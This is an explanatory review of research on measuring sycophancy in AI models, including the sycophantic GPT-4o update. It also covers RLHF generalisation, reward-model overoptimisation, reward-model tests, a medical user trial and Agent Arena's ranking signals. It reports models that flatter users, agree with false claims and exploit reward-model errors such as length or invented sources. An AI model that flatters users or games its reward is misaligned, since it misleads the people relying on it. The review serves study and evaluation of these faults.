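Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreeing with someone is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The Meta researchers wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented users and labelled the claim in each one before testing. An automated grader then sorted the responses into seven types, from strong challenge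 to explicit validation, and flagged those that failed to challenge a claim that needed it. Its judgments matched people's on about 92% of 398 examples.

The 14 models tested include GPT-4o Mini, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Their rates of inappropriate agreement ran from 0.18% to 47.88%, so sycophancy in assistants is avoidable. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by seven percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the increase came from the profile's match with the user and not from the extra text. OpenAI had said that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. These results suggest a broad effect, at least for invented users with detailed profiles.

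Sycophancy may also be more persistent than other faults. In the Russian press report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский describes a Stanford study of weaknesses that earlier papers had found in language models. Nearly half of these weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

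Researchers now disagree about whether human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three sets of human comparisons and found only a weak preference for agreement. In the Chatbot Arena votes, users preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of this preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in the Arena votes was 23.4 points, while annotators in a dataset covering five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Some of these categories may be small, since the researchers required only 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 14 points. However, the Arena result concerns the kind of conversation in which GPT-4o's flattery did the most harm.

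Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training and scored each stage on three sycophancy tests. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

These results count against the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy, but they don't refute OpenAI's account of its own update. The open models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters) and learned from fixed sets of response pairs, not from clicks in a live product. OpenAI also had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the previous one, not where sycophancy first comes from.

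The results of these tests also need careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues' tests included SycEval, which checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that the test varies the timing and strength of the objection at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The audit also cites evidence that scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers usually rely on automated judges without checking them against human perceptions of sycophancy.

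### Momentary approval and considered preferences

If people like agreeable answers, it might seem that a sycophantic model gives them what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, contains the premises of an argument against this:

1. A rating is a judgement about one response in one context. It records how good the response seemed of its kind, not whether it was good for the person overall.
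2. People use a general assistant for many purposes over a long time, so its effects go beyond any one response.
3. Preferences change as people learn facts, discover what they enjoy and reflect on what they value. The same person may approve of a response today and reject it next month.
4. Preferences usually derive from deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate wish. Someone who values their marriage may still enjoy hearing that last night's argument was their partner's fault.

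It follows that high approval straight after a response doesn't show that an assistant gives people what they want.

The premises establish only that momentary and considered preferences can differ. Showing that they often do requires evidence such as the shopping experiment described earlier, in which ratings of one chatbot fell by more than a point once buyers learned whether the product suited them. Cheng's experiments are less direct evidence, because nobody asked the participants weeks later whether they wished they had apologised.

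The third premise also leaves open which judgement should count. A preference that changes because someone learned a fact is better informed than the old one. But preferences also drift, or adapt to hardship and addictive surroundings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that these changes don't make people better informed. They conclude that developers should align an assistant with an agreed standard of good assistance instead of with preferences, whether momentary or considered.

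That conclusion could be called paternalistic. Adults are entitled to comfort or encouragement if they want it, and a company that overrides their ratings replaces their idea of what is good for them with its own. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high thumbs-up rates for disempowering conversations may reflect a robust human desire to defer, not just the weakness of short-term ratings.

The charge is strong when people know what they are choosing. Someone who says "I've made up my mind, cheer me on" should be able to get encouragement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they were getting an independent opinion, so their high ratings are not evidence that they would knowingly have chosen flattery. Telling such people about a weakness in their plan doesn't override their choice,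 because they can still go ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly write that a good assistant helps people make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best.

A middle position is to let users judge the answer, but only after they have seen the result or heard the other side. This avoids the bias of instant ratings without relying on a company's idea of how people should live. It works well for purchases, travel plans and computer code, where the outcome soon becomes clear. It works less well when users never discover a mistake, or when the assistant has changed the standard they judge it by. In those cases an evaluation also needs a standard that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

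### Tests that could have caught the fault

Evaluators can test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question from opposing standpoints and checking whether its verdict changes with the speaker. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on the same text, saying either "I wrote this" or "I did not write this", and the assistants were more positive when the user claimed to have written it. ELEPHANT, one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, contains 1,591 pairs of accounts of a Reddit dispute, one from the original poster and one from the other party's side. If a model tells both parties they did nothing wrong, evaluators can call it sycophantic without deciding who was right.

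OpenAI could have run such a test on the old and new versions of GPT-4o within hours. If the old version cleared both parties in 30% of 1,591 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the versions would be about three points, so a rise of five points would be detectable. The test should also count the pairs in which a model blames both parties, because otherwise a developer could pass it by making the model harsh. Small changes of emphasis are harder to score. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that when a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, it replied "I agree with part of that", and that it replied "Broadly, yes" to the opposite opinion. Both answers then added qualifications.

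A week after the A/B test, OpenAI could have shown users of both versions some of their own conversations and asked them to rate the advice again. If the new version's lead shrank, its early ratings had overstated its value. OpenAI would have needed to ask about the advice and not just count who came back, because sycophancy also made participants in Cheng's study more willing to return. The usage patterns in OpenAI's A/B test would have the same weakness. Nobody has shown that delayed ratings would have exposed the update's sycophancy, but public use exposed it in only about two days.

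OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured whether the update complied. Graders could have checked responses against the document without seeing user ratings. Passing this check should be a separate condition for launch, because if its score were averaged with user ratings, high ratings could offset a failure.

The wording of such a standard needs checking too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". They then trained one small model with these criteria and another with criteria for the opposite quality. The first model agreed inappropriately about six percentage points more often. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result shows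 that the risk exists but not how common it is.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The company also promised to give more weight to spot checks, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, let volunteers try some models before launch, and publish the known limitations of each update. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

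In its earlier statement, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. That choice partly answers the charge of paternalism, since people who want a warmer assistant can select one. OpenAI did not explain in either statement how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much sycophancy would stop a launch.

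## Summarisation and instruction experiments: does preference training carry over?

OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update with the same kind of user feedback it had used in training. Users also bring tasks that the training data never covered, so a developer needs to know whether preference gains carry over to those tasks. In experiments from 2023, preference-trained models still beat supervised ones on unfamiliar summaries and instructions, though how much of their advantage they kept depended on the task and the measure. Other experiments show that training too hard on the same feedback can reverse the gain.

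### Three methods and two tasks

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three methods on the same starting model, LLaMA 7B. (Robert Kirk, the lead author, is not the Kirk who led PRISM.) The first was supervised fine-tuning alone. The second, RLHF, trained the supervised model further with PPO and a KL penalty. The third, best-of-n selection, used the supervised model without further training to write n responses to each prompt, here 16, and a reward model to pick the highest-scoring one. The third method helps to show whether an advantage comes from the reward model or from reinforcement learning.

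LLaMA 7B is far weaker than current assistants, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still a useful template for newer tests.

| | Summarisation | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | About 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries | Instructions with responses from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model |
| Preference data | About 64,000 human comparisons of summaries | Human comparisons of the supervised model's responses |
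| Familiar test | Other Reddit posts | New instructions generated in the same way |
| Shifted test | News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail | AlpacaEval's prompts, and "sequential" instructions with several steps |
| Opponent | Human-written summaries | Responses from text-davinci-003 |

A typical sequential instruction asks the model to sort five emotions into two categories and explain why each belongs there. GPT-4 judged whether each response was better than the opponent's. The researchers calculated each model's generalisation gap, its win rate on the familiar test minus its win rate on the shifted one. They also compared the models directly with one another.

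### How much of the advantage survived

In summarisation, best-of-16 did better than RLHF, and RLHF did better than the supervised model, on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three had lower win rates on news than on Reddit, by similar amounts. Preference training therefore improved news summaries but did not reduce the drop in performance between Reddit and news.

The reward model generalised well to news. Its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 75.8% to 71.6%, but agreement among the human annotators also fell, from about 70% to about 66%. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 did worse on news because the supervised model wrote worse summaries, not because the reward model chose badly among them. However, the human-written summaries used for comparison also changed, and if those of news were harder to beat than those of Reddit posts, that would explain some of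 the gap.

In the instruction experiments, RLHF came first on all three sets of prompts, followed by best-of-16. The gap in performance between familiar prompts and AlpacaEval's was about equal across methods, but on sequential instructions RLHF had a much smaller gap than the supervised model. The win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 against the supervised model were about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval's prompts than on familiar ones.

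According to the paper's abstract, RLHF generalises better than supervised training, particularly when the shift is large. According to its more cautious conclusion, the results are mixed, with RLHF doing about as well as supervised training or slightly worse on the easier shifts. The conclusion is better supported, because the claim about large shifts is based only on the sequential instructions. Length could explain part of that result. RLHF models tended to write longer responses, which GPT-4 tends to rate higher, and covering more helps when a request has several steps. AlpacaEval's length correction was not yet available to adjust for this.

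Kirk and colleagues also trained OPT models, an older family, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. This time they split the Reddit posts by a single property. For example, they trained on posts of fewer than 245 words and tested on longer ones, or trained on posts from a relationships forum and tested on other forums. On average, best-of-n selection generalised best and supervised training worst. For the supervised models, changing the forum or emotional tone made almost no difference, but changing the length did. A reward model trained on the full set of comparisons scored the outputs, so it may have shared some errors with the reward models used in training.

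It is not clear why RLHF might carry over better. One explanation, which the researchers mention but did not test, is that a model in reinforcement learning practises on its own responses, including bad ones, while a supervised model sees only good examples. More recent theory offers limited help. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the error from learning on a limited sample of size n has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the bound. But the proof assumes a simple linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features, and an unfamiliar task may violate the second assumption.

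### The human check on GPT-4

Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on a small sample of summaries. They used 25 inputs for each combination of model and test set, and two people judged each one. The table gives the win rates against the human-written summaries.

| Test and judge | Supervised model | RLHF model | RLHF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
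| Reddit posts, people | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| News articles, GPT-4 | 8% | 24% | 16 points |
| News articles, people | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

In GPT-4's ratings, RLHF had no advantage on familiar posts and a large one on news, whereas in human ratings it had a small advantage on familiar posts and none on news. With so few inputs, each lead has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the human ratings neither confirm nor refute the main results.

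The researchers describe GPT-4's agreement with people as good, and on single choices GPT-4 agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. But for the supervised model's news summaries, the win rate based on GPT-4's judgments was 22 points lower than the one based on human judgments. This is the largest of four such differences, so some of it is probably due to chance. If GPT-4 was biased against those summaries, the main experiment overstates how well RLHF carried over to news. A judge therefore needs validation on the shifted task as well as on the familiar one.

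### Less varied responses

RLHF also made the models' summaries more alike. Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and used three measures of how much they varied: the share of distinct word sequences, the similarity of their meanings, and how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the supervised model's on the first two measures. The third showed no meaningful difference.

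They then compared summaries of different posts, where some variety is inevitable because the subjects differ. RLHF still produced slightly less variety, which suggests that it led the model to write in a similar style whatever the post. Best-of-16 did not reduce variety on the first two measures, so using a reward model does not by itself explain the reduction.

The researchers tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger penalties reduced variety even further and generally made the summaries worse. This is surprising, because a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the more varied supervised one, and the paper doesn't explain it.

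Pairwise comparisons can't detect this loss of variety, because a rater sees only one response from each model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a slogan, dislikes it, and asks nine more times. A model that writes one good slogan in ten slightly different forms could win every comparison and still be less useful than a model with ten different ideas. The loss matters less for summaries, because most users need only one.

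The experiment provides little evidence about chatbots, however. Initial tests on the instruction models showed no meaningful differences in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, published by the research group EleutherAI, separates variety in a model's word-by-word predictions from variety in its finished responses. It reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently, so a developer should measure variety after each stage.

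### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimisation sets in as a developer optimises harder against a reward model. The experiments would have needed too many human ratings, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

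At first, both scores rose. After a certain point the gold score fell while the proxy score continued to rise. The researchers found that two formulas describe the gold score, with d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The starting model has a score of zero. The value of a determines how quickly optimisation improves the responses at first, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers estimated a and b separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. It then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

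For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples, n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score is d(1 − 0.25d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The score's slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147.

| Samples to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
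|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

A developer who watched only the proxy score would not notice that choosing among 22,000 responses is no better than choosing among six, or that choosing among 24 million is no better than taking the first one.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The same values of a and b would put the peak at d ≈ 20, but this doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because it uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection to get the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The formula fails near the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

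Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise vary equally. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy then has a true score one point above average, on average. Stronger selection therefore produces only half the gain the proxy shows, but it doesn't make responses worse. A fall requires errors that grow as responses become less like those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where people would stop reading. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

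Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than guessing. Larger language models started with better scores and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it limited how far the model moved but did not give a better gold score at any given distance. The researchers calculated that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times along the way would add b × d × log k to the gold score if a and b stayed the same in every round, but they did not test this.

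The gold model rates consistently from a single set of preferences, whereas people get tired and disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves. The gold model and the proxies also came from the same family of models, so they may have shared errors that the experiment could not detect. Above all, an experiment with a gold model can't show what happens when people's ratings differ from what they really want, as may have happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o. The curves are good evidence that optimisation against an imperfect reward model can backfire, but developers can't use them to work out where the peak lies for real users.

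### How much comparisons can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models to find out how the best achievable score depends on the amount of data. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers recorded the highest gold score each could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses.

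They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified setting where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence a developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. The developer could safely optimise further if K is much smaller than the logarithm, but if K is much larger, the comparisons contain too little information to justify the extra optimisation.

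Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. With p set to 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 24%. The measured peaks followed the same pattern. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, almost as much, so returns clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain.

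In these tests, Aouad and colleagues enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The larger datasets therefore covered more subjects, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from more comparisons or more varied prompts. The researchers did not use human ratings or train a language model against the proxies. They used the gold score to find each peak, whereas a developer would need fresh human ratings.

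DPO can also overoptimise, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Adding a length correction to training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Reward models on unfamiliar material

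A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model, because the increase in a response's probability during training indicates how good the response is. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these implicit reward models with ordinary ones trained on the same data. They trained three base models, with 2 or 7 billion parameters, on one dataset at a time and tested them on others.

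On familiar data, the two kinds were equally good, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, it was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Two other tests changed one condition each. One switched the prompts from Reddit posts to news, and the other kept the prompts but used responses from a different model. The implicit model did worse in both. These models are old and small, but the second test resembles training, when the responses gradually change.

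Reward models also need to rank responses differently depending on who is asking. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 sets of four responses, each in a different style. For each response, they wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal answer, while a request for help explaining it to teenagers at a workshop calls for a long, casual one. They also paraphrased each prompt twice.

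Among 24 reward models, the most accurate on pairs was an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 69.97%, where guessing gives 50%. The most accurate at picking the right response out of four was a general language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four at once. It scored 49.27%, where guessing gives 25%. The smaller model ranked the four responses identically for all three versions of a prompt 58% of the time, but the larger model did so only 16% of the time. Testing the larger model with a single wording would not reveal how unstable its rankings were.

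Some reward models can use information about a person but have trouble finding the relevant part. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave reward models a user profile with about 200 statements about values and four about style. With the full profile, the best models chose the correct response less than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, they chose correctly more than 99% of the time. The design partly explains the second figure, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given the relevant statements.

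Both tests used text from language models, so they show how reward models respond to written descriptions of preferences. Real users often leave such preferences unstated.

### Better reward-model scores and better trained models

There is some evidence for choosing the reward model with the highest test score and training against it. Lin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model in two further rounds of DPO, using either an ordinary or an implicit reward model to choose the preferred responses. The ordinary one, which had generalised better, led to a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 13.9%, compared with 11.1% for the implicit one. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal errors on test data are equally robust to optimisation.

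But Zhou and Li did not train any language models, and they caution that gains on reward-model tests may not lead to better language models. A test usually measures accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary responses, while training searches for the highest-scoring responses, which may be rare or absent in the test.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a long list of invented sources, and a reward model scores such responses above all others. Only about one in 500 random test pairs would include such a response, so the error would barely affect the reward model's accuracy. Best-of-16 selection would give the user one about 1.6% of the time, rising to 14% with 147 samples and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning could make such responses common, because it raises the probability of whatever scores well. A reward model with slightly lower accuracy but without this error would be a better choice.

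Accuracy also gives equal weight to every pair, so confusing two good responses counts as much as preferring a dangerous response to a safe one, though the second mistake may harm users far more. The result of training also depends on other things, such as the starting model's abilities and the length of training. The only reliable check is to train a model and have people judge its responses.

### A step-by-step test

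A developer can combine the strengths of these experiments in one test:

1. Keep a copy of the supervised model from just before preference training and use it as the baseline throughout. If the budget allows, give a second copy extra supervised training at the same cost, to check whether any additional training would have helped as much. Adding best-of-n selection shows what the reward model achieves without reinforcement learning.
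2. Change one condition at a time. First keep the raters and use new kinds of prompts, then return to the familiar prompts and bring in raters from another background. Test later responses and later dates separately too. A final test can change everything at once, as real use does.
3. Recruit raters whose judgements played no part in training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and have the same people judge familiar and new prompts in random order. If an automated judge does some of the work, validate it separately in each condition.
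4. Match the lengths of the responses. The developer can ask both models for the same number of words, or compare results only for pairs of similar length. The second method discards data and may leave an unusual set of prompts, so it is worth reporting the uncorrected result as well.
5. Score knowledge separately, by checking the same responses against an answer key or reliable sources. Otherwise a more agreeable style could hide a loss of accuracy on the new task.
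6. Where possible, give another copy of the supervised model preference training on the new task, with a similar amount of data. This shows how much improvement was available there.
7. Generate several responses to some of the prompts and measure how much they vary.

The test prompts also have to be new to the model. The Arena experiment with Cohere's models showed how much a model can gain on prompts from the same source as its training data, so removing exact duplicates is not enough. Keeping an entire source out of training gives a clearer result.

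Developers should choose each model's settings using only data from familiar conditions. Kirk and colleagues did this because a developer choosing a model before launch doesn't yet have data from the new conditions. Choosing the version that does best on a test with such data would make that test part of the training process.

### Calculating the retained gain

Suppose the preference-trained model beats its supervised baseline in 70% of comparisons on familiar prompts and 58% on new ones. Equal models would each win 50%, so the lead above parity is 20 points on familiar prompts and 8 points on new ones:

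retained gain = (58 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 40%

This ratio is less certain than either win rate, because errors in both affect it. If s_f and s_n are the standard errors of the familiar and new win rates, in points, and r is the ratio, its standard error is approximately

√(s_n² + r² × s_f²) / 20

where 20 is the familiar lead. With 500 independent comparisons in each condition, s_f is 2.0 and s_n is 2.2, so the standard error of the ratio is about 0.12. The 95% range runs from about 17% to 63%. With 2,000 comparisons in each condition, it narrows to between 28% and 52%. Real ranges are usually wider, because votes on the same prompt or from the same person are not fully independent.

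The ratio becomes useless when the gain on familiar prompts is small. If the model wins 53% of 500 comparisons on those prompts, its true lead could be zero, and dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any result. The developer should then report the two win rates instead. Very high win rates cause a different problem, because they can't rise above 100%. A fall from 95% to 72.5% retains half of the lead in percentage points but only a third of it on the 400-point rating scale.

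A model may retain only 40% of its gain on a new task because that task offers less room for improvement. Comparing it with a model trained on the new task helps to check this. Suppose the transferred model beats the supervised baseline on 58% of the new prompts, an 8-point lead over an even split. If the model trained on the new task wins 70% of the time, a 20-point lead was possible and the transferred model achieved only 8 points of it. If that model wins just 60% of the time, the transferred model achieved 8 of a possible 10 points, or 80%, so preference training carried over well even though there was little to gain.

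The win rate also doesn't measure whether either model is good at the new task. If the supervised model writes useless legal summaries, the preference-trained model can beat it 58% of the time with summaries that are almost as bad. Comparing both models with a competent human or a stronger model would reveal this, provided the comparison is equally demanding in both conditions.

### What a null result can show

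Suppose the model wins 51% of 500 comparisons on new prompts. The 95% range for the win rate is about 47% to 55%. If the model won 70% on familiar prompts, the share of its gain over 50% that carried over is between about −17% and 27%. This rules out half the gain carrying over, but a small benefit or a small loss is still possible. To rule out a benefit large enough to matter, the developer has to decide in advance how large that is and collect enough votes.

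Even a precise null result applies only to the prompts and raters tested. It doesn't identify the cause, but the other parts of the test can narrow it down.

| Further result on the new prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The reward model predicts people's choices no better than guessing | The reward model did not generalise |
| Best-of-n selection beats the supervised model, but the RLHF model does not | The reward model generalised, but the gain from reinforcement learning did not |
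| The model trained on the new task does not win either | There was little room for improvement, or the raters could not see the difference |
| Two groups of raters have opposite preferences | The gain survived for one group, and the other group's votes cancelled it out |

Raters who can't judge a legal summary may vote almost at random, which pushes any win rate towards 50%. The last two cases therefore don't show that preference training failed to carry over. Having lawyers judge some of the same pairs would show whether the models were equally good.

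## A medical trial and live agent sessions: testing systems in use

The raters in the summarisation and instruction experiments compared finished texts but did not have to use them. Other tests come closer to real use. In a medical trial run from Oxford, people worked through health problems with a model's help. Arena's agent platform records what happens when users give AI systems their own work, and OpenAI runs unreleased models on past user conversations. These tests mostly measure results and behaviour, so they can reveal failures that a satisfied user would not report.

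### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, and also tested the models alone on the same scenarios. They concluded that the models' clinical knowledge did not carry over to the people who consulted them.

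The trial measured outcomes rather than preferences. A participant could enjoy the conversation and still leave with the wrong idea of what to do. The trial resembles the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues in this respect, since the researchers there also knew which choices were good.

A model can know the answer to a medical question and still fail to help the user. In one hypothetical case, a person has had stomach pain for a week, takes ibuprofen every day, and has noticed black stools. Together these facts suggest a bleeding ulcer, which needs urgent care. An exam question would state all three, but a real user may mention only the pain because the ibuprofen seems irrelevant and the stools are embarrassing. The model may then suggest indigestion. Even if it asks about other symptoms, it may list the ulcer as one of four possibilities, and the user may settle on a different one.

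If the user depends entirely on the model, the chance of a good outcome is

P(user supplies the facts) × P(model is right, given the facts) × P(user follows the right advice)

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, the result is about 50%. A perfect model would raise it to only 56%. If users supplied the facts 90% of the time, it would rise to 65%, but an exam score would not change, because an exam measures only the second probability.

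The control group is needed to tell whether the model helped. Suppose the model alone gets 90% of scenarios right, people using it get 50%, and people without it get 45%. The drop from 90% to 50% shows how much knowledge was lost in the conversation, but the model still raised people's scores by five points.

A trial of this size can miss a small benefit. Four equal groups would have about 325 people each. With one answer per person and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about eight percentage points. A result of "no better than the control group" would therefore be compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

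The three models date from 2024, so the trial can't show how large the gap is now. Newer models may ask better questions or give clearer advice. Recruiting participants and analysing their answers takes months, so most trials of this kind will report on models that many users have already replaced.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also compared their results with those from medical exam questions and from simulated patients, which are language models playing the user. Both methods are much cheaper than recruiting 1,298 people. If they predicted how well people would do, developers could test every new model this way and would rarely need a trial.

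Simulated patients add the conversation that an exam leaves out, but they may be too easy to help. The simulator has the whole scenario in its instructions and can describe it in clear, complete sentences, so it might mention the black stools at once. PrefDisco's simulated users had the opposite problem, because they volunteered no information.

A developer can check for this by counting how many of the important facts real and simulated participants mention in their first message and by the end of the conversation. If real people mention 60% of the facts and the simulator mentions 95%, the model will do better in the simulation than it would with real people. The developer also needs to compare how often each accepts correct advice, because a simulator that always accepts it will miss the cases where real people don't.

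Three models are too few to validate a cheaper test by its ranking. They can be ranked in only six orders, so a test with no value would get the order right by chance one time in six. The ten scenarios offer a better check, because researchers can see whether the cheaper test and the human participants fail on the same ones.

### Agents working on people's own tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks agents based on sessions in which users bring their own tasks (Arena, 2026). Each user works with one agent at a time, so Arena compares whole sessions instead of collecting pairwise votes.

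In one week around the launch, users started 160,480 tasks. Coding made up 17.5% of them, followed by research (10.8%), planning and brainstorming (10.6%), and image or video work (10.2%). Three-quarters of sessions used at least one tool, and users downloaded more than 50,000 files. In most opening messages, users delegated a whole job, but after the first response they took back control far more often than they delegated more.

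Arena assigns the main model of each session at random. To estimate its effect on a given signal, Arena calculates

effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome across all models

where the second average typically counts every model equally. Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. The average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model joins and completes 80%, the average rises to 65% and the original effects become +5, −5 and −15, although none of the three models has changed. These effects are therefore comparable within one ranking but not between dates. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the ranking reflects current models and tasks.

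In its 13 August ranking of 49 models, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol at +10.86%. The 1.33-point gap is the useful figure for someone choosing between them. Opus 5 cost $1.78 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.38.

### The signals and their revisions

Arena started with five signals and averaged them for the overall ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes major revisions to two of them in the autumn.

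| Signal | Definition in June 2026 | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | None in the changelog to 26 October |
| Praise vs complaint | Success if explicit praise in the user's messages outnumbers explicit complaints | None in the changelog to 26 October |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's attempt to fix something after a correction | From 30 September, every turn that Arena can judge counts, and repeated corrections count more |
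| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needs after a command-line error of its own, with a penalty for giving up | From 12 October, "bash reliability": failures per command, as judged by a language model |
| Tool hallucination | Failure if the agent calls a tool that does not exist | None in the changelog to 26 October |

Unlike users' praise and approval, command-line errors and invented tools don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they are weak evidence of whether the user got something useful, because an agent could run every command correctly and still produce a report that nobody wants.

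The two revisions fixed a serious problem with the old steerability and bash recovery scores, which counted only cases in which something had gone wrong. Suppose model A makes mistakes in 10 of 100 tasks and fixes 5 after the user objects, while model B makes mistakes in 40 and fixes 30. The old steerability score would be 50% for A and 75% for B, even though B leaves 10 mistakes unfixed and A leaves 5.

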